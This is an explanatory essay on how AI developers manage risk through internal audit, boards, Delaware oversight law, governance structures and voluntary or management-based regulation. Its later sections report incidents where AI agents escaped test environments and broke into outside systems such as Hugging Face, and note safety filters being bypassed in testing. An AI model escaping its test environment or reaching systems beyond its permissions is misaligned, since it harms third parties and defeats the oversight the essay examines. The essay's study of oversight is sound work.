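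Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the assessment, and that correcting them could have taken further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay would benefit society and perhaps the company too, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is weaker than it looks, because Bard's mistakes embarrassed Alphabet in front of its investors, while a dangerous model might do most of its damage to other people.

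Executives can also capture internal audit. The auditors are formally independent, but they work in the same building as the people they check, and Schuett reports that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. External auditors, who also have a role in the White House accord, are a useful complement. But they see the company only at intervals and may not know it well, and the company may be reluctant to show them its most sensitive research.

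The last limit is skill, since auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance and Schuett sees few candidates who understand both auditing and advanced AI. An auditor without the technical knowledge can confirm that a test took place but can't judge whether it was a good one. Schuett recommends hiring some auditors and teaching them about AI, and hiring some AI governance experts and teaching them to audit. But there is no established method for them to learn, because nobody has yet settled what good safety practice at a developer looks like.

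### A perfect audit of an unacceptable risk

An auditor tests whether a control works as designed by checking whether people carry it out and whether it does what its designers intended. Judging whether the design is good enough is a separate task, in which the auditor asks whether the control would keep the risk within the company's limit if it worked perfectly.

The engineer's filters operate as specified, and an auditor could correctly confirm that they were switched on for every user, that the testers made the required number of attempts, and that only 1% of those attempts succeeded. The design is still poor, because criminals will try tricks that the testers did not.

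The IIA expects internal auditors to assess both the design and the operation of controls, since it asks them for assurance on the "adequacy and effectiveness" of risk management. Design is harder to assess because it requires an opinion about what criminals might try next, whereas an auditor can test a control's operation from records.

An auditor who does both jobs well still needs criteria to judge the company against. The IIA defines assurance as a statement that increases confidence in a company's processes "when compared to established criteria". If the criterion is the company's own risk tolerance, a favourable opinion means only that the company is within a limit it set for itself.

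Suppose a developer's board accepts a 1% chance each year that criminals will use its model to kill 1,000 people. Staff design safeguards to keep the risk at that level. Internal auditors test the safeguards and find that they all work. Outside experts hired by the auditors study the design and agree that the remaining risk is 1%. The auditors then tell the board that its risk management is adequate and effective, which is correct by the board's standard.

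The public would have good reason to object. In the survey of other industries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the most lenient limit on accidents that kill 1,000 people was one in a million a year. The board has accepted 10,000 times that risk. The fault is in the number the auditors used as their standard, not in anyone's honesty or in the safeguards, so more thorough testing would not help.

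A conscientious auditor would point this out. The IIA's model lets internal auditors give advice as well as assurance, and it includes the public among a company's possible stakeholders. But it has the board set the risk appetite and refers to the "prioritized interests" of stakeholders, so the directors could hear the auditor's advice and still keep their 1%.

### What happened at the banks

Banks have used the three lines model more than anyone else, and the financial crisis severely tested their risk management. The evidence from the crisis is mixed.

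The favourable evidence comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They hand-collected data on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised their risk management, and used it to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk function was. Banks that scored well in 2006, before the crisis, held fewer private-label mortgage-backed securities, which are bundles of home loans that no government-backed agency has guaranteed. These securities were at the centre of the crisis.

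In a 2012 version, Ellul and Yerramilli also found that these banks had fewer bad loans during the crisis and that their businesses and shares performed better. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a stronger risk function had lower tail risk (the risk of extreme losses) and earned a higher return on their assets. The *Journal of Finance* published the study in 2013.

Cautious banks may both hire good risk managers and avoid bad mortgages, in which case the risk managers are not the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance, the chief executive's pay incentives and any fixed differences between banks. These controls account for a bank that has always been cautious, but they work less well for a bank whose new chief executive strengthens the risk department and sells the mortgages in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to allow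 for risk and risk controls influencing each other over time.

The unfavourable evidence comes from Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of members of both Houses. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), it found that many banks had adopted the three lines with their regulators' active encouragement. To the commission, the result appeared to be "a wholly misplaced sense of security".

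According to the Commission, banks had blurred responsibilities, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people who dealt with customers and markets. Much of the system became a box-ticking exercise. When things went wrong, senior executives pleaded ignorance. If that was not believable, they used what the Commission called "the Murder on the Orient Express defence", arguing that everyone had taken part in the decision and so no individual was to blame.

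The Commission relied on testimony and written evidence rather than a statistical comparison, so it could not show how the same banks would have fared without the model. But its explanation is persuasive, and even the model's supporters accept parts of it. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Risk management and internal audit* concedes that the model "cannot guarantee success", especially without effective challenge between the lines. *FMSB publishes spotlight review on the three lines model*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a review by a standards body for financial markets. It reports that the review considers the model a force for good but also links it to disputes about accountability and excessive duplication, problems the IIA had designed the model to prevent.

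The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled. Ellul and Yerramilli compared strong risk functions with weak ones and found that the strong ones did better. The Commission described banks that had all three lines on paper but where nobody had to obey the risk staff. Both findings suggest that the authority of the people in each role matters more than whether every role is filled. A developer would therefore gain little from appointing a chief risk officer whom the head of product is free to ignore.

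Several of the Commission's recommendations were meant to provide that authority. It wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board, and each key responsibility to belong to a named senior person, even where a group makes the decision. Accountancy Age's *Auditors acted as “cheerleaders” for questionable bank reporting* adds that a bank would need its non-executive directors, who are not part of its management, to agree before it could dismiss the head of internal audit. A law can require such arrangements more easily than it can make colleagues respect them. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* raises the possibility that banks comply with a legal duty to have a chief risk officer but treat it as "nothing more than a nuisance".

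None of this tests the whole model. Ellul and Yerramilli studied only the risk function, and they measured losses to banks, which are only part of what a crisis costs the public. In 2022, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* found no high-quality study of whether the three lines together reduce risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better but still modest. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of business units that had been audited perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units that had not, but their perceptions may not reflect an actual fall in risk.

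### Twelve developers' frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, shows that AI developers have promised to build little of this structure. The evaluators scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria in four areas, including risk governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

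The median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic did best with 49% and Cohere worst with 7%. A company that matched the best company on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, and the gap between that score and the median was larger than in any other area. SaferAI suggests the gap is so large because good governance already exists in banking, aviation and nuclear power, so AI companies could adopt it without any new science.

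None of the 12 companies described an established central risk function that coordinates all its AI risk management. NVIDIA came closest, scoring 50% because it had risk teams that could intervene, although it did not explain their exact roles in its framework. Nine companies scored zero on this measure. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft had the highest audit score, 50%, because it said that its framework was subject to independent internal audit. It did not make clear whether the auditors would examine the AI risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

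Other companies said more openly that their reviews would check compliance. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promised internal audits to verify that it complied with its policy. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could establish that Anthropic had carried out its tests on time, but not that the tests were good enough.

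Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in any detail. The officer's duties included overseeing the policy and approving decisions to train or release models. The evaluators could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. The IIA allows one person to do both, but someone who has just approved a release is unlikely to challenge it as strongly as someone else would.

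The scores are based on published frameworks, so they can make a company look worse than it is. Meta and Amazon scored zero on internal audit because their frameworks give internal auditors no role in AI safety, but Schuett's survey of big technology companies suggests that both companies do have internal auditors. Those auditors may work on AI safety anyway, or they may review only accounts and contracts.

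A company's documents can also make its practices look better than they are. The evaluators note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. They also gave companies credit for promising a process without judging its quality, so a company could score highly by promising audits and then choosing auditors who knew nothing about AI.

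There are two reasons for some caution about the evaluation. SaferAI took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the evaluation, so companies lost marks for departing from the evaluators' own ideal. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came second on governance with 38%. The evaluators disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

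Some of the scores are now out of date. The evaluators assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind, which scored 12% on governance, has also revised its framework since, though it still does not name the bodies that review it.

OpenAI's framework came closest to separating the people who launch models from the people who challenge them. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and recommends what to do, and the evaluators gave it 90% as an advisory committee. They gave OpenAI only 50% for challenge, because the company's leaders may decide without the group. The remaining internal check is then the board, which can reverse their decision.

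## The board's duty to oversee risk

The law puts directors in charge of the company, so they can reverse a decision to release a model. They leave the daily work to executives, but in ERM they approve the risk appetite, receive reports on the largest risks, question executives about those reports, and replace the chief executive if the answers are bad enough. The White House accord also calls for independent board oversight, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

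If directors neglect these jobs, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. Much of the American law on such suits comes from Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics explains in *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* that directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to the corporation under Delaware law. This limits how far the law can protect anyone else.

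### How Delaware courts built the duty

The duty to oversee risk takes its name from Caremark, a health care company whose employees had paid doctors for sending it patients. Federal law forbids such payments, and the company had to pay about $250 million. Its shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for business disputes, approved a settlement and explained that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. They are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a note for corporate lawyers, quotes his description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

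The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore it. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because they had set up a reasonable system, even though it had failed.

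The court treated a breach as disloyalty. According to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), Delaware companies routinely use their charters to excuse directors from paying for carelessness, but they cannot excuse disloyalty. A director who acts in bad faith can therefore lose her own money.

Shareholders had a rare success in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it had on sale. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings, including positive tests for listeria, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule that managers must report such warnings. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations. The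 Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient and let the suit go ahead, because directors must make some effort to oversee "mission critical" risks themselves.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. The court let the suit go ahead, and it settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, because shareholders who bring such a suit act for the company, so the victims' relatives had to bring their own claims.

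An AI developer's directors have good reason to study *Marchand*. A dangerous model threatens a company that sells little besides its models, much as listeria threatened Blue Bell. A board that never asked about model safety would therefore have a weak defense in court. It could protect itself fairly easily with a safety committee, regular reports and minutes that record its questions.

### Business risk

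The duty is much weaker when nobody is breaking the law. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on securities backed by risky home loans, and its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored public warnings about the housing market. In 2009 Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim because the warnings were signs of a worsening market, not of wrongdoing inside the bank. He held that the duty does not make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future or for misjudging a business risk. A judge who already knows that a decision turned out badly will find it hard to tell whether it was reckless or unlucky.

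That is a good reason for restraint when only shareholders stand to lose, but people who owned no shares were not parties to the case.

Directors may not run a company illegally, even if they think it will be more profitable, as the Court of Chancery explained in a 2011 case about Massey Energy, where an explosion had killed 29 miners. A board therefore has to rule out a profitable harm that a statute forbids, but decisions about other profitable harms are mostly left to its own judgement.

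A second Boeing case shows how much legal protection a well-organised board now has. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing aircraft above Portland, Oregon, and shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored dozens of "red flags", according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). The court dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. By then the board received detailed reports on safety and manufacturing, which the shareholders had used as evidence that the directors knew of the danger.

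Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the court declined to treat "the volume and depth of Boeing's reporting" as proof of disloyalty. They are partners at the firm that represented Boeing, but the reasoning they describe is sound. If detailed reports made directors easier to sue, directors would ask for fewer of them.

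Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that, after this ruling, shareholders must show that directors consciously ignored warnings that clearly signaled illegality or impending damage to the corporation, and that the warnings closely related to the harm that followed. Directors can therefore face liability even over a lawful risk if they know it is about to damage the company and consciously ignore the warnings. The test does not cover damage to anyone else.

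### A dangerous release that breaks no law

Suppose a developer's chief risk officer tells the board that each year there is a 2% chance that criminals will use a new model to shut down hospitals, which would cost other people $200 billion. The expected harm is $4 billion a year, more than the $3 billion a year the company expects to earn from the model. No law forbids the release. The directors question her for an afternoon, pay for better filters and approve the release. A year later, criminals use the model to shut down hospitals.

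Shareholders would probably lose an oversight suit, because the board had a reporting system, paid attention to it and responded. Even if they won, the money would go to the company and not to the patients or hospitals.

The result could change if the directors had never received a safety report, because the shareholders could then rely on *Marchand*. But Blue Bell and Boeing were both subject to detailed federal safety rules, and it is uncertain how strictly a court would treat a developer with few such rules to follow.

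The directors would be most exposed to liability if they knew that the release was illegal. A new AI statute therefore extends the duty of oversight without any change in corporate law. California's SB 53, for example, exposes a large developer to penalties if it breaks its published safety framework, though the company decides what goes into that framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, complains that the "Frontier Governance Framework" the company published for SB 53 in May 2026 is weaker than its Preparedness Framework. The older document applies to models used inside the company, while the newer one largely covers models released outside it. If the campaign is right, OpenAI's lawyers have helped decide which safety failures its directors could breach their duty of loyalty by tolerating.

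OpenAI has since made a decision much like the hypothetical one. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the model, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company also announced much stronger protections against misuse. Under the ordinary duty of oversight, a judge would not ask whether those protections made the risk acceptable to hospitals.

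Defenders of the present law can point out that it protects cautious boards as well. Directors who delay a profitable model to improve its safety can usually justify the delay as good for the company in the long run, and judges will rarely second-guess them. The law allows a board to guard against lawful harm but does not require it to. If the duty covered every danger to the public, judges would have to decide how safe a model should be, usually after a disaster and without technical staff. Legislatures and regulators are better placed to set that standard, and the duty of oversight would then help enforce it.

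Nobody yet knows how judges will apply these cases to AI. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Bongiorno and colleagues expect the opacity of AI systems to make internal monitoring harder. That could help directors accused of ignoring warnings, because they may not have received any.

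Oversight claims can still survive a motion to dismiss in other industries. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let one proceed in a case involving the drug maker Teligent (Jenner & Block, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, 2026). But drug making is also heavily regulated.

Recent scholarship offers little support for a broader theory. In *A Theory of Corporate Bad Faith* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, Robert Rhee lists four forms of bad faith: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of law, violation of the duty of oversight, and corporate waste. A lawful, profitable release that the board has carefully considered fits none of them.

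### Changing whom the board serves

Developers have tried to close this gap by changing what directors must aim for or who appoints them. Researchers have also proposed separate ethics boards.

| Arrangement | Legal powers | Present form | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh the public's interests as well as profit | The legal form of both Anthropic and OpenAI's business | Shareholders with enough votes can replace directors or end the status |
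| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors and must approve certain risk reports | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | A large supermajority of shareholders |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes the business's directors | A nonprofit with 11 directors, nine of whom also direct the business | State attorneys general can enforce its charitable duties and its agreements with them |
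| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards and halt a release | A committee of the foundation's board | Probably the foundation's full board, within those agreements |
| AI ethics board | Usually gives advice | Varies from company to company | Usually the company's executives or directors |

Directors of a **public benefit corporation** may protect outsiders, but they face little pressure to do so. Delaware law protects their decisions about how to balance shareholders' interests against those of outsiders if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. The directors who released the hypothetical model could probably meet that standard by explaining that its benefits outweighed the danger to hospitals.

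Shareholders can sue over the balance if together they hold 2% of a listed company or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so a group of concerned investors could plausibly bring a case, though winning it would be much harder.

As Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. Directors elected by the trustees have less reason to fear investors. But the trustees act mainly by appointing directors, which is a slow way to influence a release that the company may decide on within weeks. Their power to approve some risk reports gives them a more direct say.

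Anthropic allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent, in case the experiment went wrong. If the founders' special shares count in such a vote, the Trust's independence may depend a good deal on the people it is supposed to check.

OpenAI's foundation has the strongest formal position. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they required its business to adopt an unusual rule that, on safety and security, directors may consider only the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. A director who traded safety for revenue could not use the ordinary balancing test as a defense. However, Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained which decisions it counts as matters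 of safety and security.

The **Safety and Security Committee** can halt a release, as O'Brien (2025) describes in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but may attend the business's board meetings only as an observer. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever used its power. In May 2026 he testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He reported no pushback. His testimony is the best public evidence that any of these arrangements has slowed a release, although the details remain secret.

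The committee's independence is less impressive. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the board of the business. OpenAI then appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board and the committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, notes that his appointment left nine of the 11 directors on both boards. Those nine have to both protect the mission and increase the company's value.

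An **AI ethics board** could draw its members entirely from outside the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines several jobs it could do, including advising directors, reviewing releases and receiving complaints from whistleblowers. Its authority would come from a contract or the company's own rules. Companies have sometimes made such a board's decisions binding, as Meta did with its Oversight Board's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. But an ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything.

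Ethics boards have a discouraging record. Google announced an external council and closed it a week later, after protests over some members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. The resignations embarrassed Axon, which may have been the most the board could do. An adviser can still help directors who want advice, and Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board would add most at a company with no internal auditors.

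### What directors hear

All these arrangements depend on directors knowing when something is wrong. Boards meet periodically, and their part-time members "rely heavily on the information presented to them" (Jørgensen, *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, 2026). Directors have long had a legal right to rely on what management tells them, as Peregrine and Sorensen explain in *Can Boards Rely on AI-Assisted Management Reports?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If executives report that the filters meet the target, directors are generally entitled to believe them, even if an engineer at the company has got past the filters in 15% of her attempts.

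Jørgensen hopes that directors will use AI to analyse more and depend less on executives. A director with a good AI model could ask sharper questions about a report. But the model could not find the engineer's result in a report that omits it, so the director would also need access to the company's records or its staff.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows what can happen when directors stop trusting the information they are given. On 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

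The company disputes the implication that the board acted to protect the public. A law firm hired to review Altman's dismissal found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but employees and Microsoft, a business partner with no vote on the board, forced them to reverse the decision. Over 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had given employees and Microsoft little explanation of its decision. Documented evidence of a safety problem might have kept more of the staff on its side, but the board would have needed a way to get that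 evidence without going through Altman.

OpenAI's directors faced a new challenge in July 2026, when the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were escaping. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests on 7 July. If a board meets every three months, the chance that a scheduled meeting falls within a given ten-day period, such as the one from 27 June to 7 July, is about 11%.

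Two employees had warned top executives months before that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to emails described in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the New York Times report of 29 September. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards.

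The published accounts of these emails do not indicate that the board received them. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but the investigation began after the attack.

Directors did hear about a related problem. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff told top leaders and the board that outsiders could easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". These complaints concerned theft and spying,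 so they do not show that directors knew about the poorly monitored tests.

*OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times report, includes OpenAI's response. A spokesperson said that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, that it had slowed some development, and that it needed to improve faster. Employees told the Times that the company's president and chief information security officer made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Altman was the only executive on the board, so the director best placed to pass a warning to the board may not have known much about security.

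Executives who fail to pass on a warning may breach a duty to the company. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe the company a duty of oversight, which includes reporting red flags to their superiors or the board. This duty helps only if a shareholder finds out about the warning and sues.

Staff could take their concerns directly to directors, but they may be afraid to. In October 2026 three former OpenAI researchers alleged that the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Whoever is right, the firings might make other staff hesitate to tell a director about a worrying test result.

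Directors therefore need to be able to check risks for themselves. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's safety committee, whose members are all part-time, has any dedicated staff. A few engineers who worked for the committee and could read test records would probably help it more than another annual briefing.

The committee's power over releases also helps it get information. Executives who need its approval have a strong reason to answer its questions, which is presumably why Kolter's requests for more data delayed several models. They have less reason to volunteer information during testing, when they do not need approval, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. If the committee also had to approve risky tests, executives would first have to tell it how they planned to monitor the models.

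## Rules that rely on companies' own risk management

Management-based regulation requires companies to plan and manage their own risks instead of prescribing measures or results. For example, a government could make every AI developer plan risky tests in advance and name someone to approve them. OpenAI could also give its safety committee power over such tests without being required to.

Suppose a government wants to stop criminals from using AI models to attack hospitals. It could order every developer to install a particular filter, or it could set a target, such as testers getting past the filters in fewer than 2% of attempts. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, describes these as the traditional choices, in which the regulator fixes either the means or the goal. Under management-based regulation, the regulator instead orders each developer to study how criminals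 might use its model, write a plan to prevent this, and keep records that inspectors can read, without fixing the means or the goal. These are roughly the steps of ERM, but they are mandatory.

### Why regulators leave the planning to companies

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argue that requiring companies to plan how they will manage their own risks makes most sense when the companies differ and the harm is hard to measure. If companies are alike, a government can instead order all of them to take the same precautions. If it can measure the harm each company causes, it can set a limit and let them decide how to meet it.

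Advanced AI fits this description well. One developer's model writes software and another's makes videos, and nobody can measure the yearly chance that either will help cause a disaster. But a developer's staff know how they trained the model, which tests it failed and what customers do with it. An inspector might need months to learn as much. President Trump made a cruder version of this argument when he defended self-regulation in September 2026. He said it is "very hard" for somebody to come and "get into these models" because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

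Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. A law based on a 60% score on Cybench would have been of little use once models could solve nearly all of that test. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described a House task force's AI proposals, published less than two years earlier, as "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology.

Coglianese returned to the subject with Colton Crum in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for regulators to set fixed limits on each use. They prefer the model of a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person keeps hold of it. The comparison is a good one, but under management-based regulation the company controls the AI, and the regulator can only watch how firmly it does so.

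### What happened when factories had to plan

The best evidence on these rules comes from the chemical industry and related industries. During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Factories had to review their production processes and set their own goals, but some states, including Massachusetts, did not require them to carry out their plans.

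Bennear followed more than 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared how their toxic releases changed in states with and without planning requirements. Plants that had to plan cut their total releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less toxic waste. The extra fall was roughly 30%, which is impressive for a law that required only planning, but it lasted only about six years.

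One plausible explanation is that a review turns up cheap improvements, which a plant can discover only once. Repairing a leaking valve, for example, saves the owners chemicals they have paid for. A developer that had to review its safeguards might find similar improvements, such as warnings that nobody was reading. Its plan could also identify the hypothetical $3 billion safeguard, but the developer would have no similar financial reason to buy it, because it would mostly protect other people.

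The states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways from those that did not, and the plants reported their own releases to the federal government. Still, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which uses differences in when states adopted their programmes, also finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. In both studies, the researchers could count the pounds of chemicals each plant released. Nobody keeps a comparable count of the harm done by each AI model, so a planning law for AI could fail without anyone being able to tell.

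Whether companies have to take part matters a great deal. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes two programmes that focus on how chemical companies manage accidents. One is a federal law, section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act. The other is Responsible Care, a programme of the industry's own trade association. Under Responsible Care, managers assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and tell the surrounding community about the dangers. The programme does not specify any technology or level of safety.

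Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They found no evidence that members reduced toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence that members reduced them more slowly. They thought the lack of penalties had allowed companies to join for the reputation and change little.

Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicates this conclusion. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) found that plants in the programme released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that the programme reduced accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while most of the pollution leaves the site. If AI developers behave similarly,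 a voluntary programme should do more to stop models from damaging the developer's systems than to protect people outside the company.

### The White House accord

The American government has chosen a voluntary programme. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has one page of text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

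Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the text with a series of incidents that summer, in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached computer systems outside their test environments. The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
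- An internal team makes sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord's structure is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. It also corrects one of the main faults of plain ERM by directing controls at attacks and weapons that would mostly hurt people outside the company. A developer that followed the accord could not satisfy the external auditor with a risk register that listed mainly risks to itself, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

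The accord is much weaker on how safe a model must be. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which both the internal team and the external auditor check whether controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that the filters the engineer got past were operating as intended.

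The companies face no penalty under the accord for ignoring it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission could still bring a claim against a company that deceived its customers by advertising its compliance and then doing nothing. But Duball observes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

The Biden administration tried something similar in July 2023, when it secured voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the commitments called for outsiders to examine the companies' systems, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. Three years later, those four companies signed a document that also did not specify who would do either.

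Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and, according to Basu, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered.

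Most visible activity since then has produced further statements. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published by Government.nl on 10 November 2026, governments declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that accepted ten principles for responsible development in December. These Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting with King Charles III and are separate from the accord.

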